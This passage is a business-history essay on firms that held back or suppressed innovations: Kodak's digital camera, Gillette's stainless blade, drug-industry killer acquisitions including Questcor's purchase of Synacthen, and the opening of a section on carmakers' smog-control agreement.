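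Kodak sold 974 DCS cameras between 1991 and 1994, mostly, it seems, for news and specialist work. Even if every buyer had given up film, the short-term loss would have been tiny for a company of Kodak's size. The marketing department may have misjudged the danger to film sales, or it may have worried less about this one camera than about telling the public that film had a successor.

The refusal was brief and gave rivals little opportunity. Kodak had a comparable camera on sale within two years. In 1995 it teamed up with Canon, which had beaten it to market, on a line of professional digital cameras that both companies sold. In 2002 Kodak offered a 14-megapixel professional model for $4,995, while Canon was about to launch a 12-megapixel one at $9,000.

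### The patent money

The patent on Sasson's invention expired in 1995, since its seventeen-year term began in 1978. Marsh gives this date and the patent's number. NextShark repeats the common story that Kodak earned billions from the invention until the patent expired, but wrongly dates the expiry to 2007.

The 1978 patent is very unlikely to have earned billions. Manufacturers had sold about 10,000 digital cameras before the QuickTake and about 90,000 in total by the end of its first year. Even if the total had reached half a million in 1995, one billion dollars in royalties would have required $2,000 per camera, about twice the price of a QuickTake.

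Kodak did earn money from patents, but after 1995 the income must have come from later patents. As film sales fell, it required other digital camera makers to license its fundamental patents. Vinokurova and Kapoor call this an important source of revenue but give no total. Kodak was therefore charging rivals to use its technology rather than using the patents to keep them out of the market.

### Whether the delay cost Kodak the market

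Many accounts attribute Kodak's collapse to the cameras it did not sell. Sasson partly agrees. He told PetaPixel that Kodak resisted digital photography because it would make far less money from it, and that a different approach might have led to a different outcome. Stephen Waybright, who worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, mostly on digital imaging, objected in a comment published by MIT Sloan Management Review that the years before 1997 were the important ones.

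Kodak sold digital cameras successfully once demand arrived, which suggests that its early delay did not lose it the market. Worldwide sales reached a million a year only in 1999, and digital cameras did not outsell film cameras until 2002. Kodak led the American market in 2004 and 2005, and observers placed it third in the world, behind Canon and Sony. By then, 15 years after it turned down Sasson and Hills's camera, it had lost only some ground to firms that moved early.

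Kodak's forecasts were also fairly good. In 1978 its managers predicted that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s. George Fisher, who left Motorola in 1993 to become Kodak's chief executive, later said the company had expected digital photography to arrive faster than it did. Kodak was spending heavily on a market that barely existed. Ty Govatos, a securities analyst, estimated in 1992 that its electronic photography business had operating losses of $200 million to $400 million a year. The digital business did not break even until 2003.

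The delay may have been profitable. Kodak's film sales did not start to decline until 2001, so the company had more than a decade of film profits after the 1989 refusal. An earlier push into digital cameras would have added to its losses in those years, unless consumers had been willing to buy expensive cameras that took worse pictures than film.

Kodak's attachment to film shaped the digital products it chose. Its managers thought consumers would prefer to shoot on film and then use the pictures electronically. The Photo CD, which Kodak announced in 1990 and launched in 1992, stored about 100 scanned film pictures at roughly 18 megapixels each. Kodak hoped the detail would make rivals' electronic cameras look unacceptable. Of its products that combined film and digital technology, only the shop kiosks where customers edited and printed their pictures made a profit. Kodak might have done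 better to put the effort into cameras, but it had a good technical argument for the Photo CD in 1990, when digital cameras were poor and expensive.

### Shih's argument

Willy Shih ran Kodak's digital division from 1997 to 2003. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016), he argues that Kodak's managers understood the threat from digital photography and that the digital business could not replace the film business they were losing.

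Film was extremely hard to make. Kodak coated a sheet of plastic 60 inches wide with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, each at a precise thickness, while the sheet moved at 300 feet per minute. It then cut and packaged the film, and every step took place in the dark. Only Fuji and the European company Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to compete seriously. By contrast, suppliers would sell the parts for a digital camera to anyone, and Shih writes that a good engineer could build a camera from them. By the end of 1998, more than 70 firms had entered the digital camera market, with over 250 models. Competition pushed prices down, and no seller could protect a high margin for long.

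Digital cameras also ended Kodak's repeat sales, because someone who bought one no longer needed film. Gillette relied on repeat sales too, of blades for its razors, but it could recover from holding back a better blade, perhaps because customers who wanted the better blade still had to keep buying blades. Kodak saw this problem, and so did the instant-camera company Polaroid. In 1997 Polaroid's head, Gary DiCamillo, said of digital photography, "Unless there is a consumable component, the business model falls apart."

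The numbers support Shih on the size of the gap. If Kodak had made all of the million or so digital cameras sold worldwide in 1999 and earned $50 on each, an invented but generous figure for a crowded market, it would have made $50 million. That is at most a quarter of what Govatos thought it was losing on electronic photography each year in the early 1990s. Shih says that leaving film early would have meant giving up billions of dollars in profit, which no head start in digital cameras could have made up for.

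Shih has a personal interest in this account, because critics of Kodak's digital effort are partly criticising him. Vinokurova and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion, but he was one of the 23 Kodak people they interviewed. However, they also used company archives, analysts' reports and the trade press, and DiCamillo, who was outside the company, was describing the problem years before Kodak's bankruptcy. Shih's argument therefore has support beyond his own testimony.

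The argument has a weak point on sensors. He concedes that Sony was better placed to make them because it was an electronics company and started early. An earlier and bigger commitment might have given Kodak a profitable sensor business, even if cameras themselves made little money. But Kodak had been working on sensors since 1972 and was the first to pass a million pixels. It lacked Sony's video business, which used sensors in large numbers long before digital cameras sold well.

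Low margins on cameras explain why Kodak had to shrink, but they do not fully explain its bankruptcy. Shih puts much of the blame on the difficulty of making less film. The factories had high fixed costs, and Kodak could not keep making large batches because film expires. Eventually, a year's sales of one type of film were less than a single production batch. Cinema film covered much of the overhead until theatres switched to digital projection, and then Kodak could not cut costs fast enough.

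Kodak had also spent money and time on other businesses. In 1988 it borrowed heavily to buy Sterling Drug for $5.1 billion, then sold it in pieces in 1994. By Fisher's account, film was the only part of Kodak that produced much cash, and it could not pay for everything else. In the mid-1990s he and his finance chief looked for a buyer for Kodak and talked to Xerox, Intel and Procter & Gamble, among others, without success. From 2005 a new chief executive, Antonio Perez, bet on inkjet printers, which would let Kodak sell a consumable again. Smartphones then reduced demand for both printing and stand-alone cameras. Building the printer business while closing film factories left Kodak short of cash, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

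Fuji lost the same film market and survived. It used its skills in chemistry and coating to make other products, including medicines and cosmetics, and Shih suggests that Kodak might have done the same. Kodak would have had to leave a famous consumer business while it was still profitable, and would probably have had to keep its chemical division, Eastman Chemical, which it spun off in the 1990s and which became a major producer of chemicals, fibres and plastics. Kodak came out of bankruptcy in 2013 as a much smaller company that mainly sells commercial printing.

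## Gillette and the stainless steel blade, 1961 to 1965

Gillette, like Kodak, made most of its money from a product that customers had to keep replacing. In 1960 it launched the Super Blue, a carbon steel razor blade with a silicone coating, which soon outsold its two older blades combined. By the end of 1961 Gillette had 70 percent of the American blade market and 90 percent of the market for double-edged blades, its main product. In 1962 it earned a record $45.3 million on sales of $276 million.

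Wilkinson Sword, a much smaller British firm that made swords and garden tools, brought out a coated stainless steel blade in 1961. Gillette had already applied for a patent on the kind of coating that made such a blade work, but it did not launch its own stainless blade until late summer 1963.

### How the coating made stainless steel usable

A razor's edge is so thin that a little rust dulls it. Carbon steel can be made very sharp, but it rusts when wet, so the blade deteriorates between shaves as well as during them. The chromium in stainless steel forms an oxide layer that protects the metal. Badger & Blade's *Wilkinson Sword* reports that Wilkinson, which had worked with the German firm Osberghaus, was making stainless blades in London by 1956. It sold them mostly in Britain until it added a coating.

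The coating mattered because hair clings to bare steel as the blade cuts it, and the shaver feels a tug at the root. Meyer Shnitzler, who ran Gillette's research, tried sharper blades, but shavers could hardly tell the difference. According to *Gillette Razor Blades in the Adjustable Era*, an enthusiast's reading of the patents, Shnitzler then turned to silicone, which kept hair from sticking and made the Super Blue more comfortable. The silicone wore off fairly quickly, though. The enthusiast also thinks that bare stainless steel may tug more than carbon steel does.

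PTFE, the plastic on nonstick pans, worked better. Hair barely sticks to it, so the blade needs less force to cut. A later patent on the process, *Razor blade and method of making same*, describes a polymer that melts between 310 and 332°C. The manufacturer applies it to the edge and heats the blade until the particles fuse into a film. The heat can soften the steel, which is one reason blade makers later added a harder metal layer, such as a platinum-chromium alloy, beneath the plastic.

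Wilkinson's blade was made of coated stainless steel, so it didn't pull at the beard like uncoated stainless blades or rust like coated carbon ones. Time's *Beastly Blades* reported that men who got three shaves from the best blade then available got more than ten from Wilkinson's.

A rival's test gives some idea of how much difference a coating could make. *Method of Making Polyethylene Coated Razor Blades* (Creamer and Weissbecker, 1965) describes work for Philip Morris, the tobacco company that also owned American Safety Razor. Each tester shaved half his face with a coated blade and the other half with an otherwise identical bare one, using the same pair for six shaves. Of 54 testers, 33 found the coated blade greatly superior, 8 preferred the bare one and 13 had no preference. The inventors wanted a patent, so they had an interest in a favorable result. They also used polyethylene on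 carbon steel, so the test is better evidence for coatings in general than for Wilkinson's blade.

### What Gillette had, and why it waited

Gillette's researchers found the method for coating stainless blades while they were working on the Super Blue, and the company applied for a patent on it in 1959, before Wilkinson could. It planned to profit from the Super Blue while it developed a better stainless alloy. Gillette therefore seems to have shelved a patented method, not a finished blade. If a blade had been ready for production, the company would probably not have needed about two years to respond to Wilkinson's British launch.

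Gillette held back its stainless blade mainly to avoid cannibalising sales of its carbon blades. Suppose a man shaves 300 times a year and Gillette earns 3 cents on each carbon blade, an invented figure. At three shaves a blade, he buys 100 blades and Gillette earns $3.00. If a stainless blade gives him ten shaves, he buys only 30, and Gillette must earn 10 cents on each to do as well. If it earns only 7 cents, it makes $2.10 a year from each customer who switches, 90 cents less than before.

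If Gillette waits, it loses the full $3.00 for each customer who leaves for a rival's stainless blade. If all its customers would switch to its own stainless blade, launching makes more money than waiting only if more than 30 percent of them would otherwise leave. Gillette had little reason to expect that many to leave in 1960, when it had 90 percent of the double-edged market and no rival sold a good stainless blade. Waiting became less reasonable once Wilkinson's blades were selling out.

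Gillette also had a bad experience with stainless steel. From 1928 it sold a chromium-alloy blade called the Kroman at $1.50 for ten, according to the *Gillette Company Timeline*, which collects dates from two histories of the company. Gillette had strained its factories to rush out new products, and quality fell. In 1932 it apologised to customers and withdrew the Kroman. No record shows that this influenced the managers of 1960, but it would have given them good reason to want a better alloy before trying again.

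In the enthusiast's account, the delay was defensible because rust-resistant steel does not by itself improve the shave. This fits Shnitzler's research, which concentrated on comfort. But a blade that stays comfortable for ten shaves is better than one that stays comfortable for three, and Wilkinson's customers noticed the difference.

### Wilkinson's launch and the American rivals

Wilkinson's blade, the Super Sword-Edge, took more than 10 percent of the British market almost at once. Its reputation spread by word of mouth to the Continent and then to the United States, where Wilkinson launched the blade in June 1962. According to Time, Wilkinson's managers cared more about their expensive garden tools and refused to expand blade production quickly. In the United States they supplied the blades to hardware dealers instead of drugstores, and the dealers used them to attract buyers for the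 tools. The blades were soon almost impossible to find in stock.

Wilkinson was reluctant to build factories and fill the drugstores the way a firm that wanted to destroy Gillette would have. This gave Gillette extra time, but shavers still learned that a blade could last a week.

American Safety Razor's owner was already looking for its own blade coating by October 1962, four months after Wilkinson arrived, when Creamer and Weissbecker applied for their polyethylene patent. American Safety Razor, which made Personna blades, and Schick then both brought out stainless blades before Gillette did. Neither had carbon blade profits like Gillette's to protect, and both could win customers from Gillette, which had most of the market.

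Gillette's chairman, Carl Gilbert, eventually announced that a stainless blade would follow within months. He expected it to do little for earnings and said its main value was "increased customer satisfaction with our products". One account dates the launch to August 1963 and the *Gillette Company Timeline* dates it to September, which puts Gillette 14 or 15 months behind Wilkinson in the United States.

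Wilkinson caught up quickly, putting a comparable blade on sale about two years after Gillette applied for its patent and one year after the Super Blue appeared.

### How the patent earned money from Wilkinson's blades

Wilkinson paid Gillette royalties. Time's *The Blade Battle* (1965) reported that Gillette received them regularly and that Wilkinson's blades were based on a 1959 Gillette patent "ignored until Wilkinson came along". The enthusiast's account adds that Wilkinson agreed to pay only after a lawsuit. The lawsuit is doubtful, because no other account mentions it and the enthusiast gets some dates wrong, including that of Gillette's own stainless blade.

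The patent was probably US patent 3,071,856, on fluorocarbon coatings such as PTFE. A collector who started the forum thread *Patent 3071856* found the number on blade packs from Gillette, American Safety Razor and Wilkinson, and wondered whether the firms had traded or licensed the patent. The packs are not conclusive, because some date from the 1970s or later, but they are consistent with Gillette offering a licence to several rivals.

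A patent holder can go to court to stop a rival, but Gillette let Wilkinson use the method for a fee, and no source explains why. It did have several reasons not to try to keep Wilkinson off the market:

- The American patent issued only in January 1963, and a patent holder cannot sue over sales made before the grant. Wilkinson had been selling in the United States for seven months by then.
- Gillette had nothing to offer the customers it would have cut off, since it had no stainless blade until the late summer.
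- Rivals were working on other coatings, so stopping Wilkinson might only have helped Schick or American Safety Razor.
- A lawsuit could have ended with a court cancelling the patent.

Gillette had faced the last danger before, in 1906, when it sued a hardware dealer for selling a competitor's razors. The opposing lawyer, Clifford Dunn, argued so well that Gillette feared losing its main patent. It dropped the case, paid the competitor's legal fees and hired Dunn two months later.

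In the example above, a royalty of one cent a blade (also an invented figure) would earn Gillette 30 cents a year from a customer who had switched to Wilkinson and used 30 blades, but Gillette would have lost $3.00 on him. The full 30 cents would be a gain if the customer had never used Gillette blades. The royalty would also raise Wilkinson's costs, making it harder for Wilkinson to cut its price.

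Gillette's patent did not prevent its profits from falling, and the royalties, like Kodak's patent income, made up only part of the loss. Profits fell 8 percent in 1963, although sales rose, and another 11.5 percent in 1964, to about $37 million, including whatever Wilkinson had paid in royalties.

### How Gillette followed

Gillette was late to stainless blades, but it could make and sell them on a scale none of its rivals could match. In 1963 it spent $8 million to expand its South Boston factory, which could then make 12 million blades a day. In 1964 it sold more stainless blades than all its rivals combined. Its share of the double-edged market stopped falling at about 70 percent, 20 points below its peak.

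| | Earlier | 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Gillette's share of the American double-edged market | 90% (1961) | about 70% |
| Gillette's yearly profit | $45.3 million (1962) | about $37 million |
| Gillette's share of the European shaving market | 40% (1957) | 30% |
| Electric shavers' share of the European market | 23% (1957) | almost 40% |

Wilkinson was not the only cause of these changes. Electric shavers gained far more of the European market between 1957 and 1964 than Gillette lost, so they were probably the larger cause of its decline there. Time attributed the fall in profits to Gillette's heavy spending on promoting the new blades and to its own customers switching from carbon to stainless. Gillette had waited in order to avoid this cannibalisation, but it happened anyway about two years later, after rivals had taken some of the customers.

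The delay may still have been profitable for a time, since 1962 was Gillette's most profitable year. An earlier launch would have made blade sales drop sooner, but it might also have kept customers who tried Wilkinson's blade and never came back, and they would have brought in revenue every year afterwards. There is too little data to say which effect was larger.

Longer-lasting blades did shrink the market. Independent Pharmacist, a British trade publication, reports that demand for blades fell by 14 percent even as Wilkinson's share grew. Vincent Ziegler, who ran Gillette's razor division, warned in February 1964 that the company could no longer grow by 5 percent a year without new kinds of product. Shaving cream, deodorant and other toiletries rose from 6 percent of the division's sales in 1960 to 38 percent in 1965.

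In Britain, Wilkinson won 30 percent of the blade market, and stainless blades of all makes had almost 70 percent of sales by 1965. Gillette's British subsidiary had cut its workforce by 5 percent the previous summer. It then began making the Seven O'Clock, an old carbon steel brand, in stainless steel and sold a pack of five for 14 cents less than Wilkinson's. It aimed to keep loyal Seven O'Clock buyers and win over some of Wilkinson's. Gillette did the same in Germany with its Rotbart brand.

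Wilkinson made a pretax profit of $9.8 million in 1964 and predicted that its sales would rise 40 percent in 1965. Time's *Goliath Has the Upper Sword* reported that sales rose about 25 percent. This was still fast growth, but Wilkinson sold in 50 countries and Gillette in more than 100. Gillette launched an improved blade, the Super Stainless, in 1965, and Gilbert raised research spending to make another surprise from a rival less likely.

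Fast following worked for Gillette because the new product still suited its business. Customers bought the stainless blade in the same shops and used it in the razors they already owned, and they still had to replace it, though less often. Gillette could follow quickly because it had the patent, the factories and the brands, and because its first challenger was slow to expand. A company without these advantages could have lost far more by waiting two years.

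Gillette took the same approach in 1974, when the French company Bic began selling a disposable razor in Europe. Gillette hurried to finish its own disposable razor before Bic could reach the United States. In 1976 blades made up 29 percent of Gillette's sales and 73 percent of its profits.

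## Drug companies that buy rival projects and stop them

AT&T, Kodak and Gillette each held back something their own researchers had developed. A drug company can also shelve a competitor's work through a killer acquisition, in which it buys another firm or project to stop development and avoid future competition. This is suppression as well as shelving, because the buyer usually gets the patents too, so nobody else can finish the drug.

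In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects to see what happened when one changed owners. Researchers can track a project's progress whoever owns it because every company has to take a drug through the same stages, from laboratory tests to three phases of human trials.

### Why a company would pay for a drug and then drop it

Cunningham and colleagues built a model from two older ideas. The replacement effect explains why an established company would stop a competing project after buying it, and Gilbert and Newbery's preemption argument explains why the company would buy it.

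Suppose an established company earns 100 from its drug, and a start-up is testing a similar one. The start-up must spend another 20 to finish, with an even chance of success. If it succeeds, it earns 60 and the established company's profit falls to 30. If the established company owned both drugs, it would earn 120. (All these figures are invented.)

The start-up would earn 30 on average, half of 60, so it is willing to spend the 20. The established company would gain only 20 from a successful second drug, or 10 on average, so it would not develop the drug, but it still has good reason to buy the project. If it leaves the start-up alone, it can expect 65, the average of 100 if the start-up's drug fails and 30 if it succeeds. If it pays the start-up 10, which is what the project is worth to the start-up, and then stops the work, it keeps 90.

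This happens only when finishing the drug is neither very cheap nor very expensive. In the example, the established company would finish the drug if that cost less than 10, and the start-up would abandon it even without being bought if it cost more than 30. A killer acquisition can occur in the model even when the new drug is better than the old one, and even when the buyer is better at developing drugs than the start-up.

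If several companies sell similar drugs, all of them benefit when one buys the start-up and stops its project, so each may hope that another will pay. In the model, a purchase is still more likely when there are more potential buyers.

### How the study measured it

The projects came from Pharmaprojects, a commercial database that tracks drugs from early research to launch or abandonment. Cunningham and colleagues kept 16,015 projects that 4,637 firms had started between 1989 and 2010, and matched them to takeover records. In 22 percent of cases, another company had bought the firm that started the project.

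Cunningham and colleagues counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, on sale or in development, that treated the same disease through the same mechanism of action, meaning the same biological process. Their slides for a 2020 talk list six mechanisms for high blood pressure drugs, including those of calcium channel blockers and ACE inhibitors. A company that sells a calcium channel blocker overlaps with a start-up developing another one, but not with a start-up developing an ACE inhibitor. Nearly a quarter of the purchased projects overlapped with one of the buyer's drugs.

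Companies rarely announce that they have dropped a drug. They reported ending only 14 percent of the projects in the sample, although earlier research suggests more than 80 percent of drugs fail. The study therefore looked for signs of work on a drug in each year, such as a new patent application or another clinical trial, and treated their absence as evidence that the company had stopped.

Drugs that attract a buyer may differ from drugs that do not, so the study compared each project's progress before and after the purchase. It then compared that change between overlapping projects and the others, adjusting for the drug's age, disease and mechanism. In the three years before a purchase, the two groups' rates of progress showed no statistically significant difference.

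In any given year, about 19.9 percent of all projects showed some sign of development. The adjusted rate was 17.5 percent after a purchase by a company without an overlapping drug and 13.4 percent after a purchase by a company with one. The study's main result is this gap of 4.1 percentage points, which means development was 23.4 percent less likely to continue when the buyer had an overlapping drug.

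Most of the gap came from projects that stopped immediately. Overlapping projects were 14.9 percentage points more likely to show no further sign of work. Among projects that did not stop for good, the two groups showed no difference, so buyers seem to have ended rival projects instead of slowing them down.

### Estimating the number of killer acquisitions

"Killer Acquisitions" uses this gap to estimate how many purchases were killer acquisitions. It assumes that a drug bought in a killer acquisition has no chance of further development, while a drug bought in any other overlapping purchase has the same 17.5 percent chance as one whose buyer has nothing similar. The average for overlapping purchases would then be 13.4 percent if 23.4 percent of them were killer acquisitions. Overlapping purchases made up 22.7 percent of all purchases, so killer acquisitions made up 5.3 percent.

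If ordinary purchases instead have the 19.9 percent rate, the share is 7.4 percent. The two estimated shares correspond to 46 and 63 killer acquisitions a year. A separate calculation, based on the number of projects that stopped for good, gives at least 29 a year.

Cunningham and colleagues consider these estimates conservative, because a company that already has a similar drug should be better at developing another one, which would hide some of the effect. But their method attributes the whole gap to killer acquisitions, so the true number would be lower if overlapping buyers also stopped more projects for reasons other than preventing competition.

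### Where buyers stop the most projects

A monopolist has the most to lose from a new drug, because every customer the drug attracts is likely to be one the monopolist already has. If several companies already sell similar drugs, the new drug takes most of its customers from the buyer's competitors. If owning the new drug in the example above would add 50 to the buyer's profit instead of 20, the buyer would expect to gain 25 by spending 20, and would finish the drug.

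The data fit this reasoning. In markets with few competing drugs, an overlapping purchase cut the yearly chance of development by 6.5 percentage points, or 36 percent. The study's summary in Microeconomic Insights gives this as about 40 percent. In more crowded markets, there was no significant fall. The difference between the two kinds of market is less certain than the effect in uncrowded ones, since it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

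When a drug's patent expires, generic copies take much of its profit. A company whose patent has only a year or two left has little to protect and should treat a new drug much as a start-up would, while a company with ten years left stands to lose ten years of profit to a competing drug.

Cunningham and colleagues found that buyers were more likely to continue an overlapping project when their own patent had less than five years to run. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on competition because it comes from a much smaller sample and the difference was clear in only one of two versions of the calculation.

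### Deals just below the review threshold

American companies must notify the government of large acquisitions before completing them. During the study period, the law exempted deals worth less than $50 million and required notice of all deals above $200 million, with both figures adjusted each year. For deals between those amounts, notice depended on the size of the companies, and most small drug developers were too small to trigger it. A company that wanted to avoid review therefore had good reason to keep the price just under the upper threshold.

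Purchases of overlapping projects clustered just below that threshold, while purchases of other projects did not. Among all deals within 5 percent of the threshold, 1.8 percent of the drugs bought just below it reached the market and companies discontinued 94.6 percent. Just above it, 9.1 percent reached the market and companies discontinued 83.3 percent. The same test at an invented threshold of $150 million showed no significant difference, so the result does not simply reflect more expensive drugs being more likely to succeed.

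The samples near the threshold are small, and the percentages could reflect as few as one launch among 56 drugs below it and six among 66 above it. The clustering is probably better evidence that some buyers wanted to avoid review, although companies can also avoid it to save time and legal fees.

### Other reasons to stop a drug

Most drugs fail, and a company can have many legitimate reasons to drop one it has bought. Cunningham and colleagues tested several:

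| Possible reason | What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer kept only the best of several projects | Purchases of firms with a single drug | Development fell even further |
| The buyer wanted the technology | Whether its later drugs resembled the purchased one or cited its patents | No increase in either |
| The buyer wanted the scientists | Where the firm's inventors went | Only 22 percent joined the buyer, and their patenting fell by about 30 percent |
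| The project was already failing and cheap | Progress before the purchase, and price | No earlier slowdown and no discount |

Jason Albert, an economist who has worked on antitrust cases in health care, was only partly convinced. He points out in Economists Incorporated's *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry* that two drugs with the same mechanism may not compete, for instance if one is a pill and the other an injection, while two antidepressants with different mechanisms may compete for the same patients. If the study's definition of overlap includes drugs that don't compete and misses drugs that do, some of its comparisons are between the wrong groups.

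Albert's more serious objection is that a company with a similar drug may recognise sooner that a project will fail. It would then stop more projects early but might launch just as many drugs. Looking only at firms with a single drug does not rule this out, because an expert buyer could still recognise a hopeless drug faster than others.

The difference between crowded and uncrowded markets is a better answer to Albert. If expertise alone explained why overlapping buyers stop more projects, they should also stop more in crowded markets, and the study found no sign of this. Expertise could still explain part of the gap. Albert concluded that the study was strong but not definitive evidence that killer acquisitions occur.

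He also asked how much these purchases matter, since few of the stopped projects would have reached patients anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that about 13 more projects a year would continue without overlapping purchases. Some start-ups might never be founded without the prospect of a sale to a large company. Cunningham and colleagues accept that killer acquisitions may not always reduce welfare overall, though they doubt that allowing them is the best way to encourage new drugs.

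### The European Commission's study

The European Commission asked the consultancy Lear to check individual deals for killer acquisitions. *Ex-post evaluation* (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024) examined takeovers, licences and research agreements from 2014 to 2018. Licences matter because they can let a company control a rival drug without buying its developer.

The researchers found 6,315 deals and could tell which drugs were affected in 3,193 of them. Of these, 240 brought together drugs that treated the same disease in the same way. After 183 of those deals, a company stopped developing at least one of the overlapping drugs. The researchers set aside the cases with an apparent technical or clinical reason, such as a trial that recruited too few patients, which left 92. They then looked more closely at about half of these and found that the drug was still in development in three,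 so 89 remained.

The 89 deals are 37 percent of the 240 with an overlap. They are only suspicious, because the researchers could not establish from public sources why the companies had stopped the projects. Most drugs fail whoever owns them, so a high number of stopped projects does not by itself show that the deals caused the stops. A statistical method for picking out the most suspicious deals in advance did not help, and the researchers concluded that competition authorities would need companies' internal documents.

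Lawyers have drawn different conclusions from the study. Paul, Weiss' *Overview of the Lear Report and the DG-Comp Workshop* (2025) told clients that 37 percent of all pharmaceutical deals could involve killer acquisitions. That is wrong, because 89 deals are less than 3 percent of the 3,193 that the researchers could analyse. Freshfields' *The Dark Side of the Moon* emphasised that the study had found no conclusive evidence.

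Evidence from other industries is also mixed. *Killer Acquisitions: Evidence from European Merger Cases* (2024) examined information and communication technology deals reviewed by the European Commission and found no case in which the purchased firm's products disappeared afterwards. But companies that want to kill a product have good reason to avoid review, so their deals are less likely to be among those reviewed.

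Governments have begun to close the gap in merger review. Germany and Austria now consider a deal's value when deciding whether to review it, so they can examine the purchase of a start-up that has no sales. India added a similar threshold in 2024, and Frese, Haimi and colleagues (2025) write that it did so partly to catch killer acquisitions of drugs.

### Questcor and Synacthen

After investigating one deal, a regulator gave a fuller account of the buyer's reasons. Questcor, an American drug company, sold Acthar, an injection of the hormone ACTH. Doctors use it to treat infantile spasms, a rare seizure disorder in babies, and as a last resort for several other serious conditions. According to the legal news site JD Supra, Questcor bought the rights to Acthar in 2001 for $100,000.

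At that time a vial cost $40. By January 2017 it cost more than $34,000, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American antitrust law. Treating one baby could cost over $100,000. Questcor could charge this because Acthar was the only ACTH treatment sold in the United States. In Europe and Canada, doctors treated the same conditions with Synacthen Depot, a synthetic version made by Novartis that sold for a small fraction of the price.

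Novartis put the American rights to Synacthen up for sale, and three companies made formal offers. All three planned to develop the drug for American patients and compete with Acthar, and the FTC said they intended to sell it at a large discount. In June 2013 Questcor outbid them with $135 million in guaranteed payments. According to a case summary by NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, Questcor had allegedly done very little research on the drug and had only vague plans for it.

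Questcor said it wanted Synacthen for conditions that Acthar was not being used to treat. Arnold & Porter's *Mallinckrodt Pays $100 Million in One of FTC's Last Antitrust Actions* (2017), a law firm's account, reports that the FTC thought this was a pretext, because the two drugs are so similar that Questcor could have tested Acthar for the new uses instead. The FTC also alleged that Questcor had repeatedly identified Synacthen as a threat to Acthar.

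The purchase made financial sense even if Questcor never sold any Synacthen. Acthar sales were about $760 million in 2013, so the guaranteed payments equaled about nine weeks of sales.

The FTC did not challenge the deal when it happened. It sued with five states in January 2017, when the Irish company Mallinckrodt owned Questcor, and Mallinckrodt settled the same day, agreeing to pay $100 million. BioWorld, a trade publication, calculated that this was about 35 days of Acthar sales, which had reached $1.04 billion in 2015.

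The guaranteed payments and the settlement together cost $235 million. If a competitor had taken 10 percent of Acthar's 2013 sales, Questcor would have lost about $76 million a year, or $266 million over the three and a half years between the purchase and the settlement. A competitor with a much cheaper drug would probably have taken more. The settlement therefore did not make the purchase unprofitable, unless the lawsuit also hurt the company in other ways.

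The FTC's *Joint Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2017) sets out the other terms. Mallinckrodt had to license Synacthen to Marathon Pharmaceuticals, or another company the FTC approved, for infantile spasms and for nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disorder. It could not contact doctors or hospitals about the licensee's trials for those conditions. For ten years, it also had to tell the FTC before buying any other ACTH drug.

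Mallinckrodt kept the rights to every other use, including continued development of Synacthen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. This suggests that it had done some work on the drug, which partly fits Questcor's explanation. Mallinckrodt denied breaking the law and called key claims "unsupported and even contradicted by scientific data and market facts" in a statement published in American Pharmaceutical Review's *Mallinckrodt and FTC Resolve Questcor Matter*. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether Questcor had meant to stop Synacthen. But the drug earned Mallinckrodt nothing in the United States before the settlement, and the other bidders had lost their chance to sell it.

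### What rivals could do

The losing bidders could not import Synacthen from Europe, because Questcor held the American rights and the drug needed American approval. They could develop another ACTH drug, but would have to start again without Novartis's data. The settlement gives some idea of how much a competitor needed, because it required Mallinckrodt to hand over clinical and safety data, the formulation and manufacturing knowledge, as well as permission to sell Synacthen.

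Matching a rival's drug is much harder than coating a razor blade or buying a camera sensor from a supplier. A drug maker has to prove in its own trials that its molecule is safe and effective. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a new drug costs $800 million to $1 billion. For a disease as rare as infantile spasms, a company may struggle to find enough patients for a trial, or enough buyers to recover its costs.

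A patent on a molecule blocks exact copies, but other companies can look for a different molecule that works in the same way. About 70 percent of the projects in the study had at least one earlier project aimed at the same disease through the same mechanism. Stopping one project therefore protects a company only if no other rival is close behind. If several are, the company must buy them all, and each purchase makes the remaining start-ups more valuable.

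Regulators sometimes act before a deal goes through. In 2009 the FTC challenged Thoratec's attempt to buy HeartWare. Thoratec had a monopoly on an implanted heart pump, and HeartWare's competing pump was still in trials. When Bristol-Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, the FTC made the companies sell Celgene's psoriasis pill, Otezla, because it found that Bristol-Myers Squibb was developing the pill's most likely competitor. In both cases the FTC could point to one well-advanced competitor. It is harder to show that a drug in its first trials would have become a competitor.

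Acthar eventually faced competition from another ACTH drug, Purified Cortrophin Gel, made by the American company ANI Pharmaceuticals. The drug's sales were $101.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, 93.8 percent more than a year earlier (ANI Pharmaceuticals, 2025). It was therefore on sale by the summer of 2024, so the catch-up time was at most about eleven years from Questcor's purchase of Synacthen. Sales reached $117.1 million in the second quarter of 2026 (ANI Pharmaceuticals, 2026), almost as much as Questcor had guaranteed Novartis for the rights to Synacthen.

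## US carmakers' agreement on smog controls, 1953 to 1969

According to the US Justice Department, American carmakers worked together from 1953 to 1969 to hold back equipment that reduced smog. General Motors could not buy Ford and Chrysler, as Questcor had bought its one rival drug, but it could agree with them to hold a technology back.

### How the controls worked

A car without emission controls pollutes in three ways, according to a federal report reprinted in General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971). Fuel evaporates from the tank and carburetor, and gas leaks past the pistons into the crankcase (the housing at the bottom of the engine) and then into the air. The exhaust emits all of the car's carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides and about 60 percent of its hydrocarbons. Hydrocarbons, mostly unburned fuel, react with nitrogen oxides in sunlight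 to form smog.

Crankcase emissions were easy to control with a tube that carried the leaking gas back into the engine, which burned it. According to staff reports filed with the *Resolutions Index* of the California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board, the state agency that approved such equipment, Volkswagen's kit for older cars cost $7 to $9 including fitting. By April 1964, the reports say, the company had put the system on more than three million cars.

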